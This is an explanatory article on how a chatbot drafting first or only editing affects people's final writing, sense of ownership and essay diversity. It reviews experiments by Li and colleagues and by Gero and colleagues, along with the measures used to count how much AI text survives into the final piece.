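# Who writes the first draft: how AI-drafted text shapes the final writing of people who work with a chatbot

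## Two ways to share a text with a chatbot, and how the result is measured

People who write with a chatbot such as ChatGPT can divide the work in two main ways. In AI-primary writing, the chatbot writes the first draft, and the person gives feedback, edits and decides on the final text. In human-primary writing, the person writes the first draft and the chatbot edits it. Researchers usually compare both with independent writing, where the person works without AI. The terms "AI-primary" and "human-primary" come from *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024).

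In both arrangements, the person decides on the final text, which can mix their own sentences with the chatbot's. The arrangements differ in whether the person starts from an empty page or from the chatbot's draft.

### One essay, three ways

Take a short task: 200 words on whether cities should close their busiest streets to private cars on summer weekends. Call the writer Ana.

Working independently, Ana decides she is in favour, mostly because of a street market near her flat. She remembers that shops need deliveries, works out a reply to that objection, writes her 200 words, rereads them and fixes what sounds wrong.

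Human-primary writing follows the same steps until Ana has a draft. Then she sends the chatbot a paragraph, gets back a smoother version and uses as much of it as she likes. Li and colleagues had their software add a hidden instruction before each of the writer's messages, telling ChatGPT only to edit or polish and not to write anything new. Without this instruction, a chatbot asked to "improve" a paragraph may well add a reason that Ana never had.

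In AI-primary writing, Ana gives the chatbot the question before she has written anything. It writes 200 words in favour of closing the streets, giving cleaner air and more trade for cafés as reasons. She reads the draft, asks for a different second reason, reads the new version and perhaps asks again. Then she changes some sentences by hand and submits the text. Her street market appears in it only if she thinks to include it. Revising a machine's draft by hand is called post-editing, a term from machine translation.

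### What "who drafts first" bundles together

In 1981, Linda Flower and John Hayes proposed a theory of writing as a set of mental processes, which gave writing researchers terms for the steps that Ana and the chatbot take turns doing. Planning means generating ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating means turning the plan into sentences, which most people call drafting. Reviewing means evaluating and revising. Monitoring means continually deciding when to switch from one process to another. Writers move back and forth between these processes, and often return to the plan when they can't get a sentence right.

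In human-primary writing, the chatbot starts at reviewing. In AI-primary writing, it plans and drafts in one step, and Ana starts at reviewing, possibly without a plan of her own to compare the draft with. Which of these processes people mind giving up depends on what they write. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, sorted 109 papers on AI writing tools by the Flower and Hayes processes and interviewed 15 writers. Writers who cared most about content, such as academics, wanted to keep the planning, while those who cared most about form wanted control over the wording and revision.

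So comparing the two arrangements means changing several things at once, most obviously who supplies the ideas and who words them. Ana could split these roles by giving the chatbot her own outline and letting it write the sentences, but the chatbot can still add ideas as it writes. *From Planning to Revision* (Gero, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that AI drafts generated from people's own outlines brought in significantly more AI ideas than AI help with planning did.

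The two ways also differ in effort. Someone who writes 200 words has probably thought harder about the question than someone who reads 200 words, and that thinking could change the essay whether or not a chatbot is involved.

The quality of the starting text can also affect the result. If the chatbot's draft is better than what Ana would have written, the AI-primary essay may get a higher mark just because it started from a better draft. If the draft contains a mistake, she may leave it in. Anchoring is the tendency of a final text or judgement to stay close to its starting point, and it would presumably keep Ana close to a draft by her sister too. So an experiment in which people stay close to an AI draft hasn't yet shown an effect specific to AI.

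### What a clean comparison needs

When people in an experiment choose their own arrangement, the results reflect differences between the people as well as between the arrangements. Writers who ask for a chatbot draft may be less confident, or less interested in the topic, and their essays would have differed anyway. Random assignment removes this problem, but only for the thing the researchers randomise. Li and colleagues randomised which paid job offers their writers got, and the writers then chose whether to take the one with AI. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, randomised access to a chatbot among 200 people who wrote short stories and 400 who wrote product pitches. This is a fair test of having a chatbot against not having one, but a weaker test of who drafts first, because the people with access could use it as they pleased. Of those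 people, 91% in the story study and 83% in the pitch study asked for at least one complete draft, and they chose when to ask.

The two arrangements also have to be compared on the same task and with the same model. A newer model on one side would write better drafts, and the improvement would be mistaken for an effect of the arrangement.

Experimenters need a record of the draft, because the final text alone doesn't show what the person changed. This is the requirement they most easily neglect. Jo and Raghavan saved every conversation with the chatbot and a snapshot of each participant's text every five seconds, using an editor that blocked pasting from outside.

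Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, show how badly things can go without such a record. They examined a score, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2026, that estimates the human share of a text from the person's prompt and the finished text. The idea is that a prompt which makes the text easy for a language model to predict must have supplied much of its information. If the text carries 100 units of surprise without the prompt and 40 with it, then

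score = 1 − 40/100 = 0.6,

and the person gets credit for 60%. Amin and colleagues added eight random codes to the prompt, strings like PX-7A9-A11, and asked the model to copy them into a news article. Such a string is almost impossible to guess without the prompt and almost certain with it, so it collects a great deal of credit while adding nothing to the story. Articles from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 85% human when the evaluating model had the full prompt and 15% when it had only the part without the codes. These were the same articles, word for word.

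Better scoring would not fully fix this, because a prompt someone typed looks identical to one they pasted from another chatbot. Amin and colleagues prove that if a machine could have written the prompt, any method that uses only the transcript must, in the worst case, be wrong by at least half of the disputed contribution.

### Counting what survives

Suppose the record exists, and the chatbot's draft of Ana's essay contains this sentence of twelve words:

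*Cities should close their busiest streets to private cars on summer weekends.*

The simplest measure is word retention, the share of the draft's words that remain in the final text. If Ana changes "streets" to "roads", she keeps 11 of the draft's 12 words, or 92%.

A stricter measure counts runs of five consecutive words. The sentence has eight such runs, one starting at each of its first eight words. Ana's edit breaks the five that contain "streets", leaving only "Cities should close their busiest", "to private cars on summer" and "private cars on summer weekends". The edit therefore scores 3 of 8, or 38%, compared with 92% on the previous measure.

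Both numbers are correct. Word retention overstates the draft's influence, because an independent essay on the same question would also contain "cities", "cars" and "to". The same five-word run rarely appears in two texts by chance, so it is much better evidence of copying, but a small edit in the right place can remove many of the matches. Longer runs are even more sensitive to edits. The sentence has three ten-word runs, and changing "streets" breaks all three. Jo and Raghavan used ten-word runs for stories of 250 to 350 words and three-word runs for pitches of 100 to 125 words, where a ten-word run would span nearly a tenth of the text. They also didn't attribute a run to the chatbot if the writer had typed it in the prompt that produced the chatbot's text, a sensible rule that simpler counts omit.

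Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Changing "streets" to "roads" gives an edit distance of one if the unit is the word and five if it is the character. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) uses edit distance to study how authors edit scientific abstracts. It is a good measure of how much a text was revised, though moving a paragraph counts as a deletion plus an insertion, and long texts collect more edits than short ones. It also doesn't reflect how an edit changes the meaning. If Ana inserts "never" after "should", she reverses the chatbot's opinion, but the edit distance is only one word.

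Now the opposite case. Ana dislikes the sentence and writes her own:

*Towns must bar drivers from main roads every warm Saturday and Sunday.*

She has replaced all twelve words and kept the argument.

| | "streets" becomes "roads" | "never" goes in after "should" | Ana replaces every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft's words kept | 11 of 12 (92%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 of 12 |
| Draft's five-word runs kept | 3 of 8 (38%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 0 of 8 |
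| Edit distance in words | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Draft's opinion | kept | reversed | kept |

Under every measure based on word counts, an edit that reverses the draft's view but keeps most of its words counts as heavy borrowing, while an edit that adopts the view but changes most of the words counts as independent writing.

Researchers usually address the last column with embedding similarity. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the researcher calculates how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. An embedding of meaning should put Ana's rewritten sentence close to the original. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study in which climate experts revised an AI draft, counts a draft sentence as retained if some sentence in the final report is similar enough, whatever the wording. With a threshold of about 0.6 to 0.7, most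 of the AI's sentences had a counterpart in the final report, while most sentences in the report, which was longer, had none in the draft. These counts depend on the threshold, which has no natural value.

Other embeddings measure style. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, compared texts using a type of model trained to place writings by the same author close together, even when their subjects differ. The finding can depend on which measure is used. In Jo and Raghavan's story study, the chatbot's first drafts were very similar to one another in wording. The AI-assisted stories people submitted were hardly more alike in wording than the unassisted ones, but they were still more alike when measured with embeddings.

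A similarity of 0.7 between the embeddings of two texts doesn't show what the texts have in common. Two people who answer the same question will score well above zero even if neither has read the other's answer. Inserting "never" can reverse a sentence's meaning, but the score may barely change because the topic stays the same.

Some researchers combine measures. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) computes three overlap scores for each submission and takes the highest, because a writer can swap in synonyms, paste one long block or rearrange borrowed pieces. This catches more kinds of reuse, but it also raises everyone's score, including the scores of people who borrowed nothing.

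### A share of what, compared with what

A percentage of "AI text" can be a share of the AI's draft or a share of the final text. Retention is the share of the draft that survives. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) instead measures reliance as the share of characters in the final essay that came from AI suggestions. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) gives both figures for a single business document, a form that a professional filled in starting from an AI draft. The AI's text matched 20.5% of the professional's answers, but only 7.9% of the AI's text survived, presumably because the draft was much longer than what the professional submitted.

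The same case shows how shared material inflates overlap. Of the ten-word runs in the completed form, 26% also occur in the blank form because both contain the requester's questions. The two lower figures exclude this shared text.

In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), people wrote essays on a set topic after reading the same source texts. Essays written alone overlapped in meaning with essays written with AI. Direct copying from the source texts can hardly account for this, since it made up only about 3% to 5% of an essay on average in every group, but shared ideas and paraphrase could. An essay's similarity to AI text should therefore be compared with a baseline, which is how similar essays are to that text when their writers have never read it.

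The remaining measure is self-reported attribution, in which writers divide credit for the words and the ideas between themselves and the AI. It can capture things that no comparison of texts can, such as whether Ana had thought of the café argument before she read it. It also depends on her memory and on how she would like to have worked. Participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues often felt that an edited AI draft represented their personal style even when the style embedding placed it closer to AI text than to their own unaided writing. Attribution is also separate from psychological ownership, the researchers' term for the feeling that a text is one's own.

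### Four similarity measures on one short story

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried several of these measures side by side, with a baseline. They recruited 54 people online, dropped 7 who had used outside tools, and had the remaining 47 read O. Henry's "After Twenty Years", in which Bob waits for his old friend Jimmy, who is now a policeman and discovers that Bob is a wanted man. Everyone did both an analytical task, judging whether Bob's decision to wait was wise, and a creative one, rewriting the final scene from Jimmy's point of view.

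Each participant had an AI suggestion for one of the two tasks, with the order and the pairing balanced across participants. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task, and a five-point outline with a line about what to focus on for the creative task. It appeared beside the text editor, which is milder than AI-primary writing, where the AI draft is already the working text. For the baseline, Welzel and Vincent scored the unassisted responses against the same AI suggestion, which the people writing those responses had never read.

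The word-overlap measure divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. A structural measure compares words along with their parts of speech, an embedding-based measure compares meaning, and a sentiment measure checks whether the texts are positive or negative about the same things.

| Similarity to the AI suggestion | Analytical task: without AI | Analytical task: with AI | Creative task: without AI | Creative task: with AI |
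|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning (embedding) | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

In the analytical task, word overlap, structure and sentiment all rose significantly (p = 0.003, 0.022 and 0.002). In the creative task, only sentiment rose significantly (p = 0.021). The embedding measure rose slightly in both tasks, but not significantly.

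Much of the similarity cannot be attributed to borrowing, because people without the suggestion reached an embedding similarity of 0.670, compared with 0.707 for people who had it. With the two tasks pooled, word overlap rose from 0.093 to 0.108, so most of the overlap was there without any AI. The evidence for the increase is also weaker than the significance tests suggest. Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory and did not correct for running four of them. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by four leaves only sentiment significant in the pooled data (p = 0.004), and both word overlap and sentiment significant in the analytical task.

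The full answer always came with the analytical task and the outline always with the creative one. As Welzel and Vincent acknowledge, the design therefore can't establish that a full answer keeps people closer to the chatbot's text than an outline does. The measure also complicates the comparison, because the creative responses were stories and the outline was a list of headings. A scene could follow all five points faithfully and share very few words with them.

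This matters because of what participants reported. Writers said they had used the suggestion in 37 of the 47 assisted responses, 22 in the creative task and 15 in the analytical one. Reported use was therefore more common in the creative task, where writers got an outline and the similarity scores moved least. These writers may have exaggerated, but it seems likelier that they took something the scores measure poorly, since 22 of the 37 mentioned direction and only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrase. In 28 of the 47 responses, writers indicated that they would have answered differently without the suggestion.

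Welzel and Vincent measured "adoption", their term for how closely a response aligns with the AI's suggestion. This differs from overreliance in the strict sense, which means accepting AI output to one's detriment. They checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand and did not grade the responses, so a response closer to the suggestion may have been a better answer. Average completion times were three to five minutes longer with the suggestion, though the difference could be due to chance.

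They then built an editor with live bars that show how similar a writer's text is to saved AI text, and watched four students write in it. One student tried to push the bars down, while another concluded from the panel that there was room to rely on the AI more. A writer can lower the word-overlap bar by swapping synonyms, as Ana did with "roads", without changing the borrowed argument.

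## Essays and stories by 379 paid writers: the experiment that named the two arrangements

Li and colleagues studied how much writers value a chatbot's help and whether they value drafting more than editing. They recruited 379 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person wrote one short text and chose whether to write it alone or with ChatGPT, usually for different pay. People put a much higher price on AI drafting than on AI editing, yet those who used AI drafting for an essay enjoyed the work less and felt the result was less their own. The prices come from a randomised experiment, but the other results need more caution because they compare people who had chosen how to write.

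### The task and the two screens

The participants were US workers whose primary language was English. Li and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to write either an argumentative essay or a story, with 45 minutes to produce 200 to 250 words. The essay topics came from the TOEFL, a test of English, and included a higher tax on junk food and whether staying healthy is easier now than in the past. Each story had to include a given element, such as someone saying "Let's go for a walk."

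In the human-primary arrangement, writers composed the article themselves and could paste any passage into a separate part of the screen for ChatGPT to polish. They saw their original next to the polished version and decided what to copy back. The hidden instruction was the only safeguard against ChatGPT adding new content, and Li and colleagues do not report checking how well ChatGPT followed it.

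In the AI-primary arrangement, the software sent ChatGPT the first request, "Write an article for the statement", followed by the statement. The writer therefore started with a complete draft that contained nothing of their own, not even their opinion on the question. They could then give ChatGPT any feedback and get a revised draft, as many times as they wanted. They assembled the final article in a separate working area, where they could paste in any of the versions, edit them by hand or add their own sentences.

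The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. That detail comes from a follow-up on the same body of texts by Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*

### How a choice between two jobs becomes a price

Participants learned their topic, watched a two-minute video about the AI help and chose between two jobs. One paid $3 for writing alone. The other paid a random amount between $1.50 and $4.50 for writing with ChatGPT. The job with ChatGPT was AI-primary writing for 196 people and human-primary writing for the other 183. Everyone also got a base payment of $2, and writers whose articles readers rated in the top 10% for their topic got another $2.

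No writer chose between the two kinds of AI help, and the AI job often paid more than $3. The higher wages made it possible to measure how much extra money some people wanted for accepting a kind of help they disliked, which lower wages alone could not do. A news report, AFP Relaxnews' *Earn less but get help from AI* (2024), wrongly described the experiment as a choice between all three ways of writing, in which using AI always meant earning less.

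To turn the choices into a price, Li and colleagues used a probit model, a standard way to estimate how the probability of a yes-or-no choice changes with some quantity. Here the quantity is the difference between the AI wage *x* and $3:

probability of taking the AI job = Φ(a + b × (x − 3))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The data determine *a*, which reflects how attractive the AI job is at equal pay, and *b*, which reflects how strongly people respond to money. The price of the help is a/b, the pay cut at which the probability falls to one half.

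Suppose that *b* is 1, a value invented to make the arithmetic easy, and *a* is 0.85. At equal pay, 80% of people would take the AI job. At $2.15 the expression inside the brackets is zero, so half would take it, and at $1.50 only 26% would. The price is $3.00 − $2.15 = $0.85. This price describes the group, and some people would give up much more than 85 cents while others would want a bonus to take the AI job.

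Li and colleagues estimated the price of AI drafting at $0.85, which is 28% of the pay for writing alone, and the price of AI editing at $0.10. They also split the participants at the median of their self-rated confidence in the kind of writing they did.

| Pay people would give up | AI drafting | AI editing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $0.85 | $0.10 |
| Essays, all writers | $0.45 | $0.17 |
| Essays, less confident writers | $0.68 | $0.26 |
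| Essays, more confident writers | $0.17 | $0.08 |
| Stories, all writers | $1.24 | $0.06 |
| Stories, less confident writers | $1.36 | $0.43 |
| Stories, more confident writers | $1.01 | −$0.36 |

Writers valued ChatGPT's drafting more than its editing in every row, and less confident writers valued both kinds of help more. The negative price means that confident story writers would have wanted an extra 36 cents to let ChatGPT edit their work, although they would have given up a dollar to have it write the draft. Perhaps writers who are proud of their sentences have little use for an editor but would still like to be given a plot.

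The estimates for smaller groups are not very precise. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for the prices, and dividing 379 people by kind of help, task and confidence leaves an average of about 47 per group. The gap between $0.85 and $0.10 is based on everyone's choices, so it is much more reliable than the 36-cent figure.

The pay cut is smaller when measured by the hour, because drafting with AI was faster. The model of completion times predicts that an average person takes 13.7 minutes working alone and 11.3 minutes when paid $2.15 to work with AI drafting. Hourly pay therefore falls 13%, from $13.12 to $11.41.

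### Compared with writing alone

After the task, participants rated statements such as "I feel ownership over the final article" from 1 to 5. They also rated how willing they would be to take responsibility if someone criticised the article for deceptive content, similarity to someone else's writing, invasion of privacy or discrimination. Li and colleagues measured the time taken and counted errors with LanguageTool, a grammar and spelling checker.

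The table shows Li and colleagues' estimates of how each AI group differed from people who wrote alone, adjusted for characteristics such as age and writing confidence. Parentheses mark differences that were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues used a stricter threshold for significance for the ratings because they tested several related questions at once.

| Difference from writing alone | Essays: AI-primary | Essays: human-primary | Stories: AI-primary | Stories: human-primary |
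|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | −3.8 | (+0.9) | (−1.5) | (−0.8) |
| Grammar and spelling errors | −2.6 | −2.9 | −1.6 | −2.2 |
| Ownership | −1.32 | (−0.08) | −0.75 | (−0.20) |
| Enjoyment | −0.48 | (+0.17) | (−0.10) | (+0.09) |
| Able to express creative goals | −0.59 | (+0.21) | (−0.24) | (+0.01) |
| Responsibility: deceptive content | −0.53 | (−0.18) | −0.45 | (−0.39) |
| Responsibility: similarity to others' writing | (−0.33) | (−0.04) | (−0.32) | (−0.38) |
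| Responsibility: privacy | −0.73 | (−0.32) | (−0.33) | (−0.51) |
| Responsibility: discrimination | −0.60 | (−0.26) | (−0.17) | (−0.35) |

Writers of AI-drafted essays felt less ownership of them than people who wrote alone. The difference was 1.32 points on a scale that spans four points, the largest in the ratings. They were also less proud of their essays and found them less unique, but they were about as satisfied with the quality. Gero and colleagues later also found that ownership fell most when AI did the drafting.

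AI drafting had fewer drawbacks for story writers than for essay writers. Story writers who used it felt less ownership and less responsibility for deceptive content than those who wrote alone, but their enjoyment and sense of self-expression did not differ significantly. They also did not save significant time. Li and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT can readily supply an essay's structure and evidence, which take most of a writer's effort, but was still poor at inventing new plots or adapting a story to feedback.

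The answers about responsibility are harder to interpret, because nobody had criticised the articles and refusing responsibility had no consequences. A low rating could mean that the writer didn't care what the article said, or that they blamed the company that made ChatGPT for the part it wrote. A writer who blamed the company might still check the draft carefully. But the answers do suggest that some people will submit a text under their own name without feeling fully responsible for it.

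In the follow-up, Li and colleagues had 786 other people rate the articles. Articles from the AI-primary arrangement in particular were rated significantly higher than those written independently. Among readers who didn't know how the articles were written, AI-drafted essays made up 64% of the top-rated tenth but only a third of all essays.

### The two AI arrangements against each other

Most of the table compares writing with AI to writing without it. Deciding who should draft first requires comparing the two AI groups with each other.

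On essays, AI-primary writers finished 4.7 minutes sooner than human-primary writers but gave lower ratings for ownership (by 1.24 points), self-expression (0.80) and enjoyment (0.65). They were also less satisfied with the process, less proud of the essay and less likely to consider it unique. All of these differences are statistically significant. The number of errors was almost the same.

Li and colleagues report significant differences in willingness to take responsibility only between AI-primary and independent writing, not between the two AI groups. In the essays, the AI-primary writers seem less willing to take responsibility than the human-primary writers, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. But in the stories, the human-primary writers were about as reluctant as the AI-primary writers, and slightly more so on three of the four questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people feel less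 responsible when the chatbot drafts than when it edits.

Story writers differed little between the two arrangements. Those who used ChatGPT only for editing reported a higher mental load than those who used it for drafting (p = 0.022), perhaps because they had to invent the story and also deal with ChatGPT's version of every passage they sent. The ownership estimates differed in the same direction as for the essays, but Li and colleagues report a significant difference only in comparison with writing alone.

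### Two scores for how alike the texts are

A writer can't see whether their article resembles everyone else's, so Li and colleagues measured similarity separately. They turned each article into an embedding and calculated the distance between each pair of articles written on the same topic under the same arrangement. A larger distance means the two articles are less alike in meaning.

Two scores summarise the distances between articles. The remote clique score is an article's average distance to all the others, averaged over all articles. The Chamfer distance score is an article's distance to the most similar other article, also averaged over all articles.

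An invented example shows why both scores are useful. Suppose four people each write an essay, and any two of the essays are 0.5 apart. Both scores are 0.5. Now suppose instead that the essays form two pairs, with a distance of 0.1 within each pair and 0.7 between essays in different pairs. Each essay's average distance to the other three is (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.5, so the remote clique score is still 0.5. The Chamfer score drops to 0.1, because every essay now has another only 0.1 away.

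AI-primary essays were less diverse than independent and human-primary essays on both scores (p < 0.001 in every comparison). AI-primary stories were also less diverse than independent stories on both scores, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.021 and 0.043), and less diverse than human-primary stories on the remote clique score (p = 0.042). Human-primary texts, whose sentences ChatGPT polished, were not significantly less diverse in meaning than independent ones, so the measurable reduction came with AI drafting.

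The Chamfer score tends to fall as a group grows, because each text has more chances of a close match. Group size can't explain the result for essays, since the independent group was the largest and still had the higher diversity.

However, the design probably exaggerated the effect. The software requested the drafts from ChatGPT, using the same wording for everyone with the same topic. If the writers had written their own requests, some would have told ChatGPT which side to take or which story to tell, and the drafts would have varied more. The wording may even have encouraged one side, since "an article for the statement" can mean an article in favour of it. Li and colleagues did not report which side the essays took, so it is unclear how much of the similarity came from shared opinions.

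### Nobody measured how much of the draft survived

Li and colleagues present no evidence on one obvious explanation for the low diversity, which is that people pasted ChatGPT's draft into the working area and left most of it alone. Their appendix lists 19 outcomes for individual writers, from mental load to coherence, but none compares the submitted article with a draft. They also don't report how often writers asked for a new version, although their software displayed each writer's whole exchange with ChatGPT.

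This omission limits what can be concluded from the other results. A writer who submitted the first draft unchanged and a writer who went through six versions and rewrote the ending both count as AI-primary. If their ownership ratings differed greatly, the average of −1.32 would describe neither of them, and someone who wants to keep a sense of ownership might only need to edit more.

The predicted time for an AI-primary writer was over 11 minutes, and reading 250 words takes only a minute or two, so many people presumably did more than read and paste. They could have been rewriting, sending feedback and reading new drafts, or just thinking about whether the article would do.

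Later studies have kept better records. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that people edited an AI paragraph less often and less heavily than the researchers had expected. Jo and Raghavan counted an average of 3.57 chatbot requests per writer in their story study.

### People chose their own arrangement

Li and colleagues randomised the job offers but not the use of AI, so everyone in the independent group had turned down AI help at the wage they were offered, and everyone in the AI groups had accepted it.

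Many writers refused the AI help they were offered. The follow-up counts 407 texts, slightly more than the first paper: 142 AI-primary, 107 human-primary and 158 independent. If the two offers were split in the same proportions as among the 379 writers, about two thirds of the people offered AI drafting accepted it, as did a little over half of those offered AI editing.

People also knew their topic before they chose whether to use ChatGPT, so someone with a strong view on the junk food tax could have taken the $3 and written alone, while someone with no view could have taken ChatGPT's draft. These two writers might have rated their enjoyment and ownership differently even without ChatGPT.

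Li and colleagues tried to deal with this by using regressions that held measured characteristics (covariates) constant, including gender, age, race, education, writing confidence, pay, familiarity with ChatGPT and how often people used it. If confident writers both avoid AI and feel more ownership, adjusting for confidence removes the part of the gap due to confidence, as long as the rating measures confidence well and the model has the right form. But none of the covariates measured whether a person had an idea for the topic, cared about it or was in a hurry.

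Some of the covariates could also introduce errors. Participants reported their familiarity with and use of ChatGPT only at the end, after some had just written an article with it, so the arrangement may have affected their answers. Pay is a bigger problem. The statistical model uses the pay for the job each person chose, which is always $3 for independent writers. Among people who chose AI, someone who accepted $1.50 probably wanted the help much more than someone who accepted $4.50. Adjusting for pay therefore mixes the effect of money with differences in how much people wanted AI.

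Selection could explain some of the time saved, because people in a hurry would choose the quicker job, and some of the enjoyment gap, because people who like writing would choose to do it themselves. But it may make the reduction in spelling errors look smaller than it is, since poor spellers have more reason to want help. Selection could explain the lower diversity only if people who accept a chatbot's draft would have written unusually similar essays without it. That is possible, but a much simpler explanation is that their drafts came from the same source.

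The experiment allowed a better test because it set the AI wage at random, which makes the wage what economists call an instrument. People offered $4.50 for AI drafting were on average the same kinds of people as those offered $1.50, but more of them would accept. Suppose 80% of the high-wage group and 30% of the low-wage group used AI, and average ownership was 3.0 in the high-wage group and 3.5 in the low-wage group, including everyone who wrote alone. Raising AI use by 50 percentage points would then have lowered average ownership by 0.5, so AI drafting would have lowered ownership by 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 point among the people whose choice depended on the wage.

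This method is weak here because it assumes the wage affects ownership only through the choice of job. Someone who earns $4.50 might also try harder, or feel better about the article, than someone who earns $1.50 for the same work. The estimate would also have been imprecise, with fewer than 200 people for each kind of help.

Li and colleagues could have made an even simpler check, with no assumption about wages, by comparing all 196 people offered AI drafting with all 183 offered AI editing, whatever arrangement they chose. This properly randomised comparison would have measured the effect of offering one kind of help instead of the other, which is smaller than the effect of using it. They reported their results by chosen arrangement instead.

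In the follow-up, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the higher quality ratings of AI-assisted articles don't allow a causal interpretation, because writers picked their own arrangement. The same objection applies to the first paper's results on time, ownership and responsibility, which are often worded causally.

### Why pay most for the help people liked least?

Li and colleagues were puzzled that people gave up more money for AI drafting even though nearly all the undesirable differences appeared in the AI-primary group. They offer several possible explanations.

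One possible explanation is that people expected too much of ChatGPT. They had heard a lot about it in the media and may have thought its drafts would suit them better than they did. The price depends entirely on expectations, since participants chose after a short video and before any writing. Li and colleagues support this explanation with a question about how confident people would be if they wrote in the same arrangement again. People who had used AI drafting for a story gained 0.50 points more confidence for essays than those who wrote alone, but only 0.12 points more for stories. They seem to have discovered ChatGPT's limits at the task they had just tried and still hoped it would do better at the other. The pattern is weaker among essay writers, who gained 0.24 points for essays and 0.39 for stories, a difference that could be due to chance.

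Another explanation is that people were willing to give up money to save time. Independent writers earned $13.12 an hour, so the 3.8 minutes saved on an essay were worth about 83 cents, more than the 45 cents people would give up for the help. For stories, the estimated saving of 1.5 minutes was worth only about 34 cents and wasn't statistically significant, yet people would give up $1.24. They may have expected to save more time than they did. They may also have been paying for an idea, which would fit Li and colleagues' suggestion that a draft is especially useful for inspiration in creative work.

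Li and colleagues also note that Prolific workers write to get paid and that an article for a study has little effect on their lives. The workers may therefore not mind much if the article doesn't feel like theirs, and they may have had little reason to learn how to get a better draft out of ChatGPT. Li and colleagues expect that people who write for the sake of writing would pay less for AI drafting, and that people writing an important business proposal might value editing more.

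If the low stakes are the reason, the writers may not have made a mistake. A person can truthfully report that an essay doesn't feel like their own and still think that was a fair exchange for finishing sooner. Offering the same people a second job would have helped to test this. If the price of AI drafting had dropped after they tried it, that would suggest they had expected too much, while a price still at 85 cents would suggest they had known what they were giving up.

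## An essay drafted by AI from the writer's own outline

Li and colleagues let people choose whether to use ChatGPT, and their software requested each draft before the writer had contributed any ideas. Gero and colleagues avoided both problems by randomly assigning 253 people to write a short argumentative essay either alone or with AI help at one stage, and by having the AI draft from the person's own outline. People whose essays the AI drafted still felt less ownership of them than any other group did. They also credited the AI with more of the ideas than people who had used it for planning did, and their essays got the best marks.

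### Help at one stage only

Every participant produced an outline, then a draft, then a revised essay of 200 to 300 words. Suppose Ana gets her question about closing streets to cars. In the group without AI, she does all three steps alone. In the planning group, the AI offers suggestions for her outline, and she writes and revises the essay herself. In the revision group, she outlines and drafts alone, then gets specific suggestions she can apply directly. In the drafting group, she writes her own outline, including the street market and the deliveries, and the AI turns it into a complete essay for her to edit.

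The revision group did human-primary writing. The drafting group did AI-primary writing, except that the person supplied the plan. Comparing these two groups therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of who words the essay than anything in Li and colleagues' experiment. Because people were assigned at random, a difference between the groups can't be explained by less interested people choosing the AI draft. The comparison doesn't equalise effort, though, because people in the drafting group never had to write 200 words from scratch.

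The paper's abstract gives the direction of the main results but no figures for each group. The figures, and much of the detail about the procedure, come from two secondary accounts: a machine-written summary of the paper by Gero and colleagues, and *Write the bad first draft yourself*, an undated online lesson on working with chatbots. The two accounts agree on how much writers credited to the AI. Only the summary gives the quality scores and the size of the drop in ownership, and only the lesson gives a figure for retention. Those numbers are therefore less certain than the ranking of the groups.

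### Ownership, credit and marks

Gero and colleagues measured ownership by asking writers how much they agreed with the statement "I feel this piece of writing is truly mine". To measure attribution, they asked writers to estimate what share of the text and what share of the ideas came from the AI. Human experts and a language model graded the essays out of 9, using criteria adapted from the IELTS English test.

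| | No AI | AI planning | AI revision | AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | highest | slightly lower | lower | lowest |
| Text credited to the AI | 2–4% | 10–24% | 10–24% | 57% |
| Ideas credited to the AI | 2–4% | 11–16% | 11–16% | 27% |
| Quality out of 9 | 5.69 | 5.85 | 5.79 | 7.27 |

The ranges for planning and revision cover both groups together. The 2–4% in the first column is presumably noise, because those writers had no AI to credit.

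Ownership in the drafting group was 1.65 points lower, which may be relative to the other two AI groups combined, the comparison Gero and colleagues had planned. If so, the drop from writing alone was larger. This figure can't be compared directly with the 1.32-point drop that Li and colleagues found for essays, because the questions and possibly the scales differ, but ownership fell in both studies.

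In the table, planning help appears to barely lower people's sense of ownership, but participants often ignored the AI's planning suggestions or found that they repeated what they already had. Help that people don't use will do little to lower their ownership or improve their essays. A planning assistant that gave Ana her main argument might lower her sense of ownership much more.

A single question is also a crude measure of ownership. Polimetla, Gero and Glassman (2025) divide creative ownership into nine parts under three headings: how the work relates to the person, how the person made it, and the conditions under which they made it, including collaboration. Ana could recognise her street market in the finished essay and still feel she had done little of the work. Someone else could spend half an hour editing an essay that contained nothing they cared about. Both might give "truly mine"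 the same middling score, although a tool that helped one would do little for the other.

### What a retention of nine tenths means

*Write the bad first draft yourself* reports that about nine in ten runs of five consecutive words in the AI draft remained in the final essay. If that is right, most people edited very little, or a few people edited a lot.

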